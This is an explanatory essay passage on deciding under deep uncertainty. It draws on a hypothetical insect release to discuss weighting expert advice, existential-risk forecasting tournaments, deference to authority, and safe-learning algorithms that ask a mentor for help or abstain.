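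None of these replies settles the matter for a donor who wants to do the most good over all time. The insect agency has a narrower duty to people it can describe, and may reasonably set aside effects whose direction nobody can judge. That doesn't justify ignoring the unborn people in the table, because both models predict that release makes them worse off.

### Consent and compensation

The agency can publish a table like the one above, showing what each group could gain or lose under every model that competent people defend. It can then identify who is able to refuse the risk. The farmers can decline to buy the insect, and the beekeepers can vote or sue. The neighbouring country can object but may have no way to stop insects crossing the border, so the agency should seek its agreement before release. People not yet born can do nothing, so the agency should appoint someone to argue for them.

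It should also work out who would pay if things went wrong. If the values were sums of money, the other three groups would need 9,000 after a disaster, a hundred times what the farmers gain from a harmless release. Insurance would cost at least 9 under the main model, which the farmers could easily afford, but at least 180 under the rival, which is twice their gain. If insurers won't sell cover at a price the farmers can pay, a promise of compensation is worth little. Money also cannot bring back a dead person or an extinct pollinator. Payments made before the release, or a share in its profits, at least reach people while they can still use them. A pilot in a district whose residents have agreed to it would avoid much of the problem, provided that the insects stay there.

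## Choosing advisers and combining what they say

The agency has to decide who is competent before it can list what each group could gain or lose under every model that competent people defend. People usually choose advisers by their record. A farmer, for example, can remember whose forecasts came true. But nobody has released the altered insect, so no adviser has a record of predicting what it does in the wild. The agency can't test its advisers on that question any more than it can test the model, so it needs some other reason to trust those advisers.

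### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably trust one expert over another when the two disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, ratings and credentials, interests and biases, and past records.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these, and he explains how a novice can use them. Most people can't say now whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will know. If someone keeps predicting such things correctly, novices can infer that this person has knowledge they lack. The method depends on the answers becoming obvious later. For the insect, that would happen only after the release, so the agency has to use advisers' records on related questions, such as how fast other insects spread.

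A novice usually can't judge an expert's premises, but can watch experts debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never answers, the first probably knows more. The agency can use this evidence even if nobody ever learns which expert was right. The evidence is weak, though, because a well-coached speaker can also seem quick and well informed.

Interests are easier to check, since officials can find out who pays an entomologist without understanding entomology. Goldman cites research which found that 38% of studies of new cancer drugs with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. Companies may have chosen to study more promising drugs, but the gap is large enough to justify some suspicion. Outsiders will find it much harder to notice a bias that a whole field shares, such as a tendency to exaggerate results to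 attract funding.

Credentials show that established members of a field think someone has mastered its methods. They help the agency find a qualified ecologist, but they don't show that ecologists' methods work for an unprecedented release. Agreement among experts is useful only if they didn't all get their opinion from the same source.

Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether novices can settle disputes between experts. In the insect example, Goldman's evidence seems good enough to rule out an adviser who is unqualified or has a strong financial interest, but not to choose between two honest specialists who put the chance of harm at 0.1% and 2%.

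### When to trust an expert's intuition

Experts often rely on judgements that they can't fully explain. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for studying the errors in such judgements, and Gary Klein for studying the skill of people like firefighters. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition:

- The environment must be regular enough that some signs reliably indicate what will happen.
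- The person must have had the chance to learn those signs, through long practice and quick, clear feedback.

An experienced fire commander can meet both conditions when sensing that a building is about to collapse, but long-term political forecasters do not. Kahneman and Klein cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that highly educated specialists did no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

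People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. One early twentieth-century physician often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. He was usually right, because he did not wash his hands and so infected the patients.

The same person can have reliable intuitions about some questions and not others. An entomologist who has bred insects for thirty years can probably tell whether a colony will thrive in a cage. But they have never seen what an altered insect does to a whole landscape, so their feeling that it will be harmless deserves little weight. The entomologist may feel equally sure of both judgments. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy.

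When both conditions are missing, the agency should ask for reasons it can examine and give the feeling itself almost no weight. Statistical formulas often predict better than experts in fields where the signs are weak, but building one requires many similar past cases, which the agency doesn't have. It could instead use Klein's "premortem", in which team members imagine that their plan has ended in disaster and take two minutes to write down why. Someone might then mention a plant virus that both models leave out, though the agency couldn't learn from the exercise how likely the virus is.

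### Cooke's method of weighting experts

Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation* that people turn to experts when other data are missing, which makes it hard to check the experts' accuracy. In the classical model, a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts therefore also answer calibration questions from the same field. The organisers know the answers to these questions or will learn them later.

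For each question, an expert typically gives three values. The expert thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest. The method then scores the expert in two ways:

- **Calibration** measures how well these percentages match the true answers. The score is the probability that an expert whose percentages were right would do at least this badly by chance.
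- **Information** measures how precise the expert's ranges are, compared with spreading the probability evenly over the whole scale.

Suppose a geneticist and an ecologist each answer 20 questions about past trials, such as what percentage of the insects survived a month. For simplicity, the geneticist answers 20, 50 and 80 to every question, and the ecologist answers 40, 50 and 60.

| | Expected | Geneticist | Ecologist |
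|---|---|---|---|
| True answers below the lowest value | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Between the lowest and middle values | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Between the middle and highest values | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Above the highest value | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Calibration score | – | 0.83 | 0.006 |
| Information score | – | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Calibration × information | – | 0.19 | 0.007 |
| Share of the total weight | – | 96% | 4% |

Both scores use relative entropy, the measure of distance that Hansen and Sargent used for misspecified models. For calibration, the formula is

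2 × number of questions × R(observed shares‖expected shares)

The ecologist's result is 2 × 20 × 0.311, or about 12.4. Under the usual approximation (a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom), an expert with accurate percentages would do this badly only about 0.6% of the time. For information, the geneticist's four ranges cover 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of the scale, which gives

(2 × 0.05 × ln(0.05 ÷ 0.2)) + (2 × 0.45 × ln(0.45 ÷ 0.3)) ≈ 0.23

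Hanea and Nane describe in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* how the two scores combine into a weight for each expert. The ecologist's information score is five times the geneticist's, but the ecologist's calibration score is nearly 140 times lower, so narrow ranges can't make up for being wrong too often. Many applications also set a minimum calibration score, often 0.05, which would exclude the ecologist.

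Suppose the geneticist puts the insect's chance of harm at 0.1% and the ecologist puts it at 2%. With equal weights, the average is 1.05%, so the agency should run the pilot. With Cooke's weights, which are based on the experts' answers to twenty questions about other insects, the average is about 0.17%, so the agency should release the insect instead.

### How well the weights work

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke) examines 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. Weighting experts by their performance beat weighting them equally in all but one study. But that comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to test them, which favours experts who happened to do well on those questions.

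A fairer test is to set the weights with some of the calibration questions and check them against the rest. Performance weighting is less accurate on this test, and Colson and Cooke call the drop an "out-of-sample penalty". The record of 32 wins in 33 studies therefore overstates how well an agency should expect performance weighting to do on new questions.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) tested how well the methods predicted single values. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights improved predictions by 29% over a simple average of their middle values, and weighting the distributions by each expert's performance improved them by 43%. Much of the gain therefore came from using full distributions, which doesn't require judging which experts are better.

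These results are a good reason to use calibration questions when the target question resembles them, but a much weaker reason to use them in the case of the insect. The geneticist may be good at judging how uncertain a survival rate is and still have no idea whether the insect will displace a pollinator. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that researchers can rarely check experts' performance on the target questions themselves.

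### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A large forecasting tournament in 2022 compared subject knowledge with proven forecasting skill on questions about the survival of humanity. The organisers knew these forecasts would be hard to check. Just before the tournament began, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) described existential risk as a field with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

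The tournament ran from June to October and had 169 participants. Of these, 89 were experts, mostly in fields such as nuclear weapons, disease and artificial intelligence (AI). The other 80 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts over periods of up to about two years. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives each group's median estimates:

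| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. AI specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that few people changed their minds and neither group moved materially after four months of discussion, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions because they were unlikely to be proved wrong soon. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future.

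Another explanation is that the debate was poor. Some participants later complained about slow comment threads and mostly anonymous teammates. A follow-up project therefore brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Karger, one of the organisers, said in an interview that participants had spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the topic and largely understood each other's arguments (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Even so, they barely converged. They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring them closer together, but they expected the best of these to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

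The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about human extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The wording of a question can also greatly change the answers. In a separate survey, the public's median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in one version and one in 15 million in another, which asked for odds and gave different examples. Specialists may be less easily swayed, but nobody had tested that. For the insect, a shift from 0.1% to 0.5% would change the decision, so the agency should ask its advisers the same question in more than one format.

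### Checking the forecasts against events

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and another that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, which made the formulas hard to beat.

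Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. In climate technology, the experts were further off. They expected machines to capture 0.6 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

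The study found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions about events up to 2025 and their estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate forecasters did not share a distinctive view of 2100, so a minister could not settle the dispute by following them.

Short-term forecasting skill may still be useful for long-range questions, because the study compared accuracy with beliefs about 2100, and nobody yet knows which of those beliefs are right. The experts' better results on AI count slightly in their favour, since some superforecasters doubted the danger partly because they expected slow progress. But a person can predict AI test scores correctly and still be wrong about whether AI will kill anyone.

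The absence of a catastrophe so far is very weak evidence for the superforecasters' estimate over the experts'. If the risk were the same every year, the experts' 20% by 2100 would imply a 99.1% chance of no catastrophe in the first three years, and the superforecasters' 9% a 99.6% chance. Three years without a catastrophe are therefore only about half a per cent more likely on the lower estimate.

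More data on ordinary questions won't show how accurate forecasters are on questions that can't be checked. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million settled forecasts, which generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how quickly this success fades on other kinds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard of catastrophic risk estimates from several AI models. This makes forecasts much easier to update, but an AI model's record, like a superforecaster's, comes from questions whose outcomes are already known.

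### Why independence matters

Suppose three advisers each have a 70% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. A majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

(0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) + (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

If fifteen independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 95% of the time. But if they all repeat what they heard from one source, the majority is right only 70% of the time, however many advisers there are. Adding advisers can also reduce accuracy, because if three independent advisers are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only about 35% of the time.

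Goldman makes a similar point with a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Hearing from a follower adds nothing to hearing from the guru. The same is true of an assistant who agrees with the boss 80% of the time, if the assistant is just as likely to agree when the boss is wrong. A second opinion adds evidence only if

P(second expert agrees | first expert is right) > P(second expert agrees | first expert is wrong)

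Whether advisers reached their views independently can decide what the agency does. Suppose it considers its two models equally likely to be correct, and then three advisers all back the main model. Each has a 70% chance of backing the correct one. If they reached their views independently, the chance that the rival model is correct falls from 50% to about 7%, and the agency should release the insect. If they all rely on one cage experiment, the chance falls only to 30%, and the agency should run the pilot, which is the better choice above 17%.

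Advisers who share some information can still be partly independent. According to Goldman, they may have separate evidence, such as different experiments, or one may have examined the other's reasons critically and been ready to reject them. The agency should therefore ask each adviser where their data came from and what would have changed their mind. It should also collect their estimates before they meet, since afterwards it can't easily tell whether they reached the same view independently or copied each other. Opinions from several AI models may be less independent than they seem, because developers often train the models on much of the same text.

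### Averaging estimates or reporting the disagreement

On the tournament's 38 settled questions, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual forecast, although it did not beat extending the current trend. People's errors must have partly cancelled out. No such result exists for the estimates about 2100, and averaging a group's opinions won't reveal a danger that the whole group has overlooked.

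The agency also has to choose a way of averaging. Suppose three advisers put the chance of harm at 0.1% and two put it at 2%:

| Method | Combined chance of harm | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | release |
| Geometric mean (fifth root of the five estimates multiplied together) | 0.33% | release |
| Ordinary average | 0.86% | pilot |

If the two worried advisers raised their estimates to 20%, the median would still be 0.1%. Using the median protects the agency from a single wild guess, but it can also hide a well-founded warning. The ordinary average would reflect the warning, but one careless adviser could raise it just as easily.

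An average can also give a result that no adviser believes. Suppose one adviser is nearly certain that 10% to 20% of the insects will survive the winter, and another is nearly certain that 80% to 90% will. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 45% to 55%, which both advisers consider almost impossible. Averaging their probability distributions keeps both possibilities, which is one reason Cooke and colleagues recommend combining distributions. But if the agency publishes only the mean of the combined distribution, readers won't see that the advisers disagreed.

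Karger argues for publishing the experts' and superforecasters' estimates side by side. Both groups may be wrong, but publishing both estimates lets people say where they disagree and why. He also notes that officials find it hard to act on a number without an explanation. Separate estimates with reasons would let a minister ask why two of the five advisers are worried about the insect. If both advisers rely on the same unpublished experiment, the agency can try to repeat it.

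The agency still has to choose an option using the advisers' estimates. It can average the estimates, or treat them as a set and use maxmin expected utility, which in this case means choosing the pilot. Because that rule depends on the most pessimistic estimate, the agency has to decide which advisers to include. Checking their data, qualifications and interests can help, though it can't show whose estimate is right.

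## Deciding when to ask, act alone or hold back

Suppose the agency's scientific panel puts the insect's chance of harm at 0.1%, while its officials, after reading the same files, put it at 2%. The officials should release the insect if they adopt the panel's figure, but run the pilot if they give both figures equal weight. Release is the better choice only if they give the panel's figure more than about 83% of the weight. Philosophers disagree about whether the officials should weigh the two figures at all, given that the panel knows more than the officials do.

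### Replacing your own reasons or weighing them

Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, adapts the philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of political authority to defend deference, which means adopting an adviser's judgement in place of one's own. She argues that if a person conscientiously judges that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working it out themselves, the authority's belief should replace their other reasons on the question rather than add to them. She calls this pre-emption. Similarly, drivers who stop at a red light because the law requires it don't weigh the law against being in a hurry.

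Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes and criticises Raz's main argument, which is about track records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the panel is right on 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions and the officials on 70, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 34 questions, and the panel will be right on 27 of those. Officials who always defer to the panel will be right on 90 questions, compared with about 80 if they follow their own view in a randomly chosen half of the disagreements.

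Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashed green 75% of the time and red otherwise, and the subjects had to predict the next colour. Rats always chose green, so they were right 75% of the time. People chose green on about 75% of trials and red on the rest. If the order is random, that strategy succeeds only

(0.75 × 0.75) + (0.25 × 0.25) = 62.5%

of the time. People lost accuracy by departing from a simple rule that they had no way to improve on. But no adviser was involved, so the result doesn't measure how much weight people give to advice. *Authority or Autonomy?*, a paper on the philosophy and psychology of deference, questions the common complaint that people are unwilling to defer to experts. To check it, researchers would first have to settle when people ought to defer.

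Lackey answers that the officials could also get 90 questions right by treating the panel's opinion as evidence so strong that it always outweighs their own reasons. The track record therefore doesn't show that they should disregard those reasons. They might even do better by overruling the panel only when they were almost certain. If they did so in five of the 34 disagreements and were right in four, they would get 93 questions right.

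Lackey also argues that pre-emption leaves people defenceless against terrible advice, such as a doctor telling a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. Zagzebski replies that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. But the patient can recognise the advice as absurd only by comparing it with what they already know, which is a way of weighing it. A person who may not weigh advice also has no way to choose between two authorities who disagree. Lackey would treat experts like witnesses at a trial, where jurors hear both sides and assess all the evidence.

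Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, offers a better defence of deference. An expert has usually considered the layperson's evidence already, so a layperson who adds it to the expert's opinion counts it twice. He limits the argument to cases where the layperson has no reason to believe any of the following:

- The layperson has relevant evidence that the expert lacks.
- The expert is relying on considerations from outside the field.
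- Equally rational people could draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

Grundmann also warns against rejecting a claim just because it seems absurd. A rope around the equator could stand 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round if it were lengthened by 12 metres, which most people find hard to believe. An official who thinks an ecologist's estimate is ridiculous should look for independent grounds for rejecting it, such as the opinions of other ecologists.

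These limits on deference seem right, but the last one rules out much of what the agency would like to defer on. Competent scientists defend both 0.1% and 2% as the overall chance of harm, so the officials have reason to think the evidence permits more than one conclusion. By Grundmann's standard, they may still defer to the panel on how far the insects fly, if specialists agree about that, but not on the chance of harm. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* also rejects any policy of always adding an authority's reasons to one's own or always replacing one's own with them.

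### What the adviser doesn't know

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, distinguishes two kinds of complete deference. Let H be a claim, such as "it will rain tomorrow", and let Q be the adviser's probabilities. Someone who treats the adviser as an "expert" adopts the adviser's probability as it stands:

P(H | the adviser's probabilities are Q) = Q(H)

Someone who treats the adviser as a "guru" first adds X, the information that they have and the adviser lacks:

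P(H | the adviser's probabilities are Q) = Q(H | X)

Elga uses the word "guru" differently from Goldman. In Elga's example, a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5%, but you have been secretly seeding the clouds. You should believe what the forecaster would believe if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopt her 5%.

The insect agency might have a confidential report that the insects carried a plant virus in a foreign laboratory. If the panel hasn't seen the report, its 0.1% estimate is out of date. The officials should show the panel the report and ask for a new estimate rather than adjust the figure themselves, because the panel is better at judging what the report means. If the panel thinks such a report is twenty times as likely for a harmful insect as for a harmless one, its estimate will rise to about 2%, and the agency should run the pilot.

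Elga thinks complete deference is rarely right, even in this form. He would believe a forecaster who predicted snow, but not one who predicted that it would rain eggplants. People can also be wrong about who is a good adviser. Elga recommends giving an adviser's opinion the same weight as one's own when their judgement is equally good. Otherwise people could conclude that they were better judges than their advisers just by counting disagreements and assuming that the advisers had made most of the mistakes.

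### Why small risks add up

Even an official who knows how to use the panel's advice can't ask for it every time. Suppose one official approves insect releases, and each approval has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of getting through 1,000 approvals without one is

0.999^1,000 ≈ 37%

Nobody can make up for a catastrophe, so the official should multiply the chances of safety together rather than average them. A 99.9% success rate would be excellent if the official could make up for each failure later.

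In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) use this product as the goal for a learning program. Most theories of machine learning assume that no single mistake does too much harm, so a program can try everything and keep what works, which is a poor way to train a surgical robot. Their program can instead ask a mentor, such as a human surgeon, for help. The mathematics applies equally well to an official who can consult a panel.

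In each round, the agent (the program or person that has to act) sees a new case. It either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent never learns how risky an action was, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. Its performance depends on how far it falls short of the mentor:

regret = mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round − agent's chance of doing so

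The agent can learn about cases it hasn't asked about only if they are related to cases it has asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume that copying what the mentor did in a similar case is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in this one. They assume the difference in safety is at most a constant times the distance between the two cases, and call this local generalization.

### When questions can become rare

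Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help more and more rarely will almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would.

The proof uses cases that vary along a single scale. Imagine that the scale is temperature, and that it divides into 10,000 short stretches. In each stretch, one of two actions is completely safe, and knowing which one gives no clue about any other stretch. The wrong action has a risk that rises to one in 20,000 in the middle of the stretch and falls to zero at both ends. If the agent makes a million decisions and asks 1,000 questions, it learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the stretches. It has to guess in the rest, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes with an average risk of one in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about

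e^(−450,000 ÷ 40,000) = e^(−11.25)

or one in 77,000. The agent could solve this particular example by asking 10,000 well-placed questions. In the general proof, the number of stretches grows faster than the number of questions, so most stretches remain unknown.

An agent can do better if the mentor's policy is simple enough. The agent must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the mentor's answer in one case must give information about other cases. For example, a mentor might approve every release below a certain temperature. The agent doesn't know the cut-off, but once the mentor approves a release at 20 degrees, the agent can infer that the mentor would also approve one at 15.

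A standard measure of this simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which the policies in a class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Temperature cut-offs have a VC dimension of one, because no cut-off approves the warmer of two cases and rejects the cooler one. Plaut and colleagues' result requires a finite VC dimension and cases that don't cluster too heavily in any small part of the range. If an opponent can choose every case, their proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of simplicity that is infinite for temperature cut-offs.

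Under these conditions, both the agent's regret and the proportion of cases in which it asks shrink towards zero as the number of rounds grows. It follows this procedure:

1. Give every policy in the class a weight (or use a finite sample that closely represents the class).
2. Ask the mentor about a few cases at random, and lower the weight of policies that disagree with the answers.
3. In each new case, use the weights to choose a policy and see what action it recommends.
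4. Ask the mentor if the case is far from every earlier one in which the mentor took that action. Otherwise, act.

The random questions keep mistakes rare, while asking about unfamiliar cases keeps the risk from each mistake small.

Questions can be "rare" in this sense and still be very frequent. With one feature, such as temperature, the limit on the number of questions grows roughly as the number of decisions to the power 5/6. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that allows 100,000 questions for a million decisions. If the cases differ in ten ways, the formula gives about 720,000. Insects can differ in far more than ten ways, so the theorem gives an official no grounds to stop consulting the panel soon.

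### The mentor may be wrong

The agent is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the mentor. A mentor with a 0.05% chance of causing a catastrophe in each decision has about a 61% chance of getting through 1,000 decisions without one, and a perfect copy would do no better. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether."

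Under deep uncertainty, nobody can check whether the mentor is almost always safe. The agent also asks for help mainly in unfamiliar cases, which may be unfamiliar to the mentor too. A surgeon who has done an operation 500 times can guide a robot that is new to it. But the agency's panel, like the agency, has never seen an altered insect in the wild, so its answer may be just another guess.

Local generalization can fail as well. An official who judges a new insect strain safe to release because it differs from an approved one by a single gene could be wrong if that gene lets the insect carry a plant virus. The two strains would then pose very different risks despite their genetic similarity. Plaut and colleagues' agent needs a measure of distance that reflects the features that make cases similar, though it doesn't need to know what those features are.

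### Other ways to learn safely

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) explains why every such method needs strong assumptions. In the paper's "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action permanently leads to high rewards and the other to low rewards. An agent with no other information can't tell which is which without trying one, and then it is too late to change. A method therefore has to assume that mistakes are recoverable, that the agent already knows enough to stay safe, or that someone can help.

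A follow-up paper extends the earlier result to agents that must earn rewards as well as stay safe, and whose actions affect the situations they face later. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and its questions again become rare.

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter (2020) described an agent that keeps a set of possible models of its world and plans for the worst of them, much as in maxmin expected utility. It can also hand decisions to a mentor. In Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning (2019), the agent delegates some actions to an adviser so that it can avoid traps. The agent in Liaw and Plaut's *Learning When Not to Learn* (2026) has no mentor but can abstain.

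| Method | Main assumptions | What the agent achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | The agent's initial list of models includes the true one or a close approximation | Safety, with rewards judged from whatever situation the agent has reached |
| Kosoy | There are finitely many situations and hypotheses, and the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes the best one | Close to the best possible reward in the long run |
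| Plaut and colleagues | Knowledge transfers between similar cases, and the mentor's policy belongs to a known and simple class | Close to the mentor's reward |
| Liaw and Plaut | Abstaining is always safe, and the results of acting change gradually between similar cases | An average shortfall from the best choice that shrinks towards zero |

Kosoy's agent can do better than its mentor, which Plaut and colleagues don't promise. But it relies on a mentor who never takes an unsafe action, and the insect agency can't confirm that about anyone. Cohen and Hutter's assumption fails if every model on the list is wrong, which is misspecification again. Judging rewards from wherever the agent has ended up is also a weak standard on its own, because an agent already in Hell, where no action makes any difference, would pass.

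### Abstaining without a mentor

Liaw and Plaut give the agent a policy that works well in familiar cases. In each new case it can follow the policy or abstain. Following the policy gains at most 1 but can lose any amount, while abstaining always scores 0.

Caution is provably necessary. If very unfamiliar cases are common enough, an agent that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss. But caution isn't always enough. If every case is extremely unfamiliar, the agent can't find out where acting would help without risking disaster, so it has to keep abstaining. Abstaining also teaches it nothing about what would have happened if it had acted.

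The method draws a trusted region around the familiar cases and divides it into small cells. The agent always abstains outside the region. Inside it, the agent follows the policy in each cell until results show that this is harmful there. The region's radius grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so it only doubles when rounds increase from 1,000 to a million. The agent still makes mistakes inside the region, but the limit on how quickly results can change keeps those mistakes from being disastrous.

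In this model, each good decision can gain up to 1, so more than 10,000 of them could outweigh a loss of 10,000. Such a loss is therefore not a catastrophe in the usual sense. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only over a fixed number of rounds. This makes the model better suited to the risk of a company going bankrupt within a year than to the risk of a pollinator going extinct.

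The assumption that abstaining is safe matters even more. A robot that stops in the middle of an operation may kill the patient. Abstaining isn't clearly safe in the release example either, because farmers would keep using the existing chemical. Before the agency can use a method based on abstention, it has to ask what would happen if it did nothing.

### A test for asking

These results and the arguments about deference suggest a practical test:

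1. If the case closely resembles ones that a trusted adviser has already decided, follow those decisions. Check that the similarities are the ones that affect safety.
2. If the case is unfamiliar but any likely error is small and repairable, act and watch what happens.
3. If the case is unfamiliar and an error could be irreparable, ask someone who has knowledge you lack, unless waiting for the answer would cost more than the likely error.
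4. If nobody has such knowledge, hold back, but only if inaction is itself safe. Otherwise, compare the dangers of acting and not acting, and look for a smaller or more reversible step.

For a single decision, the agency can estimate what asking is worth:

value of asking = expected utility with the answer − expected utility without it − cost of waiting

Suppose the agency gives its main model a 90% chance of being correct, so releasing the insect has an expected utility of 70.7. An adviser who identifies the correct model 80% of the time offers to study the question. If the adviser supports the main model, the rival model's chance of being correct falls to about 3%, and the agency should release the insect. If the adviser supports the rival, its chance rises to about 31%, and the agency should run the pilot. Averaged over both answers, the expected utility is 77.3, a gain of 6.6. If delay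 lowers utility by 10 a year, the study is worth waiting for if it takes less than about eight months.

An adviser who is right less than about 65% of the time wouldn't be worth asking, because the agency should release the insect whatever the adviser says. An adviser who relies on the same cage experiment as the main model, and would support the model whether or not it was correct, wouldn't be worth asking either. Both calculations assume the agency knows how reliable its adviser is. If it can't estimate that, it can at least consider whether any answer would change its decision.

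Asking is also pointless if the stakes are low enough. If a harmful release caused a loss of only 100 and people could repair the damage, releasing would be the better choice under both models, so the agency wouldn't need to find out which one was correct.

If no adviser can help, the agency should look closely at the value of holding back. Suppose, as before, that the pest has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe worth −10,000. Over 20 years, the expected loss from declining would be about 198. If release would remove the danger from the pest, the expected loss from release on the rival model would be lower, at 102. The pilot might still be the best choice, but the agency couldn't justify declining on the grounds that declining is safe.

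Sometimes there is no time to ask. Suppose a technician finds a hole in the pilot's netting, and each hour of delay adds a 0.1% chance that the insects will escape and do damage worth −10,000. Waiting an hour for the panel has an expected loss of 10. If sealing the hole unnecessarily would waste supplies worth only 1, the technician should seal it immediately and call the panel afterwards. The panel can decide in advance which steps staff may take in an emergency without asking.
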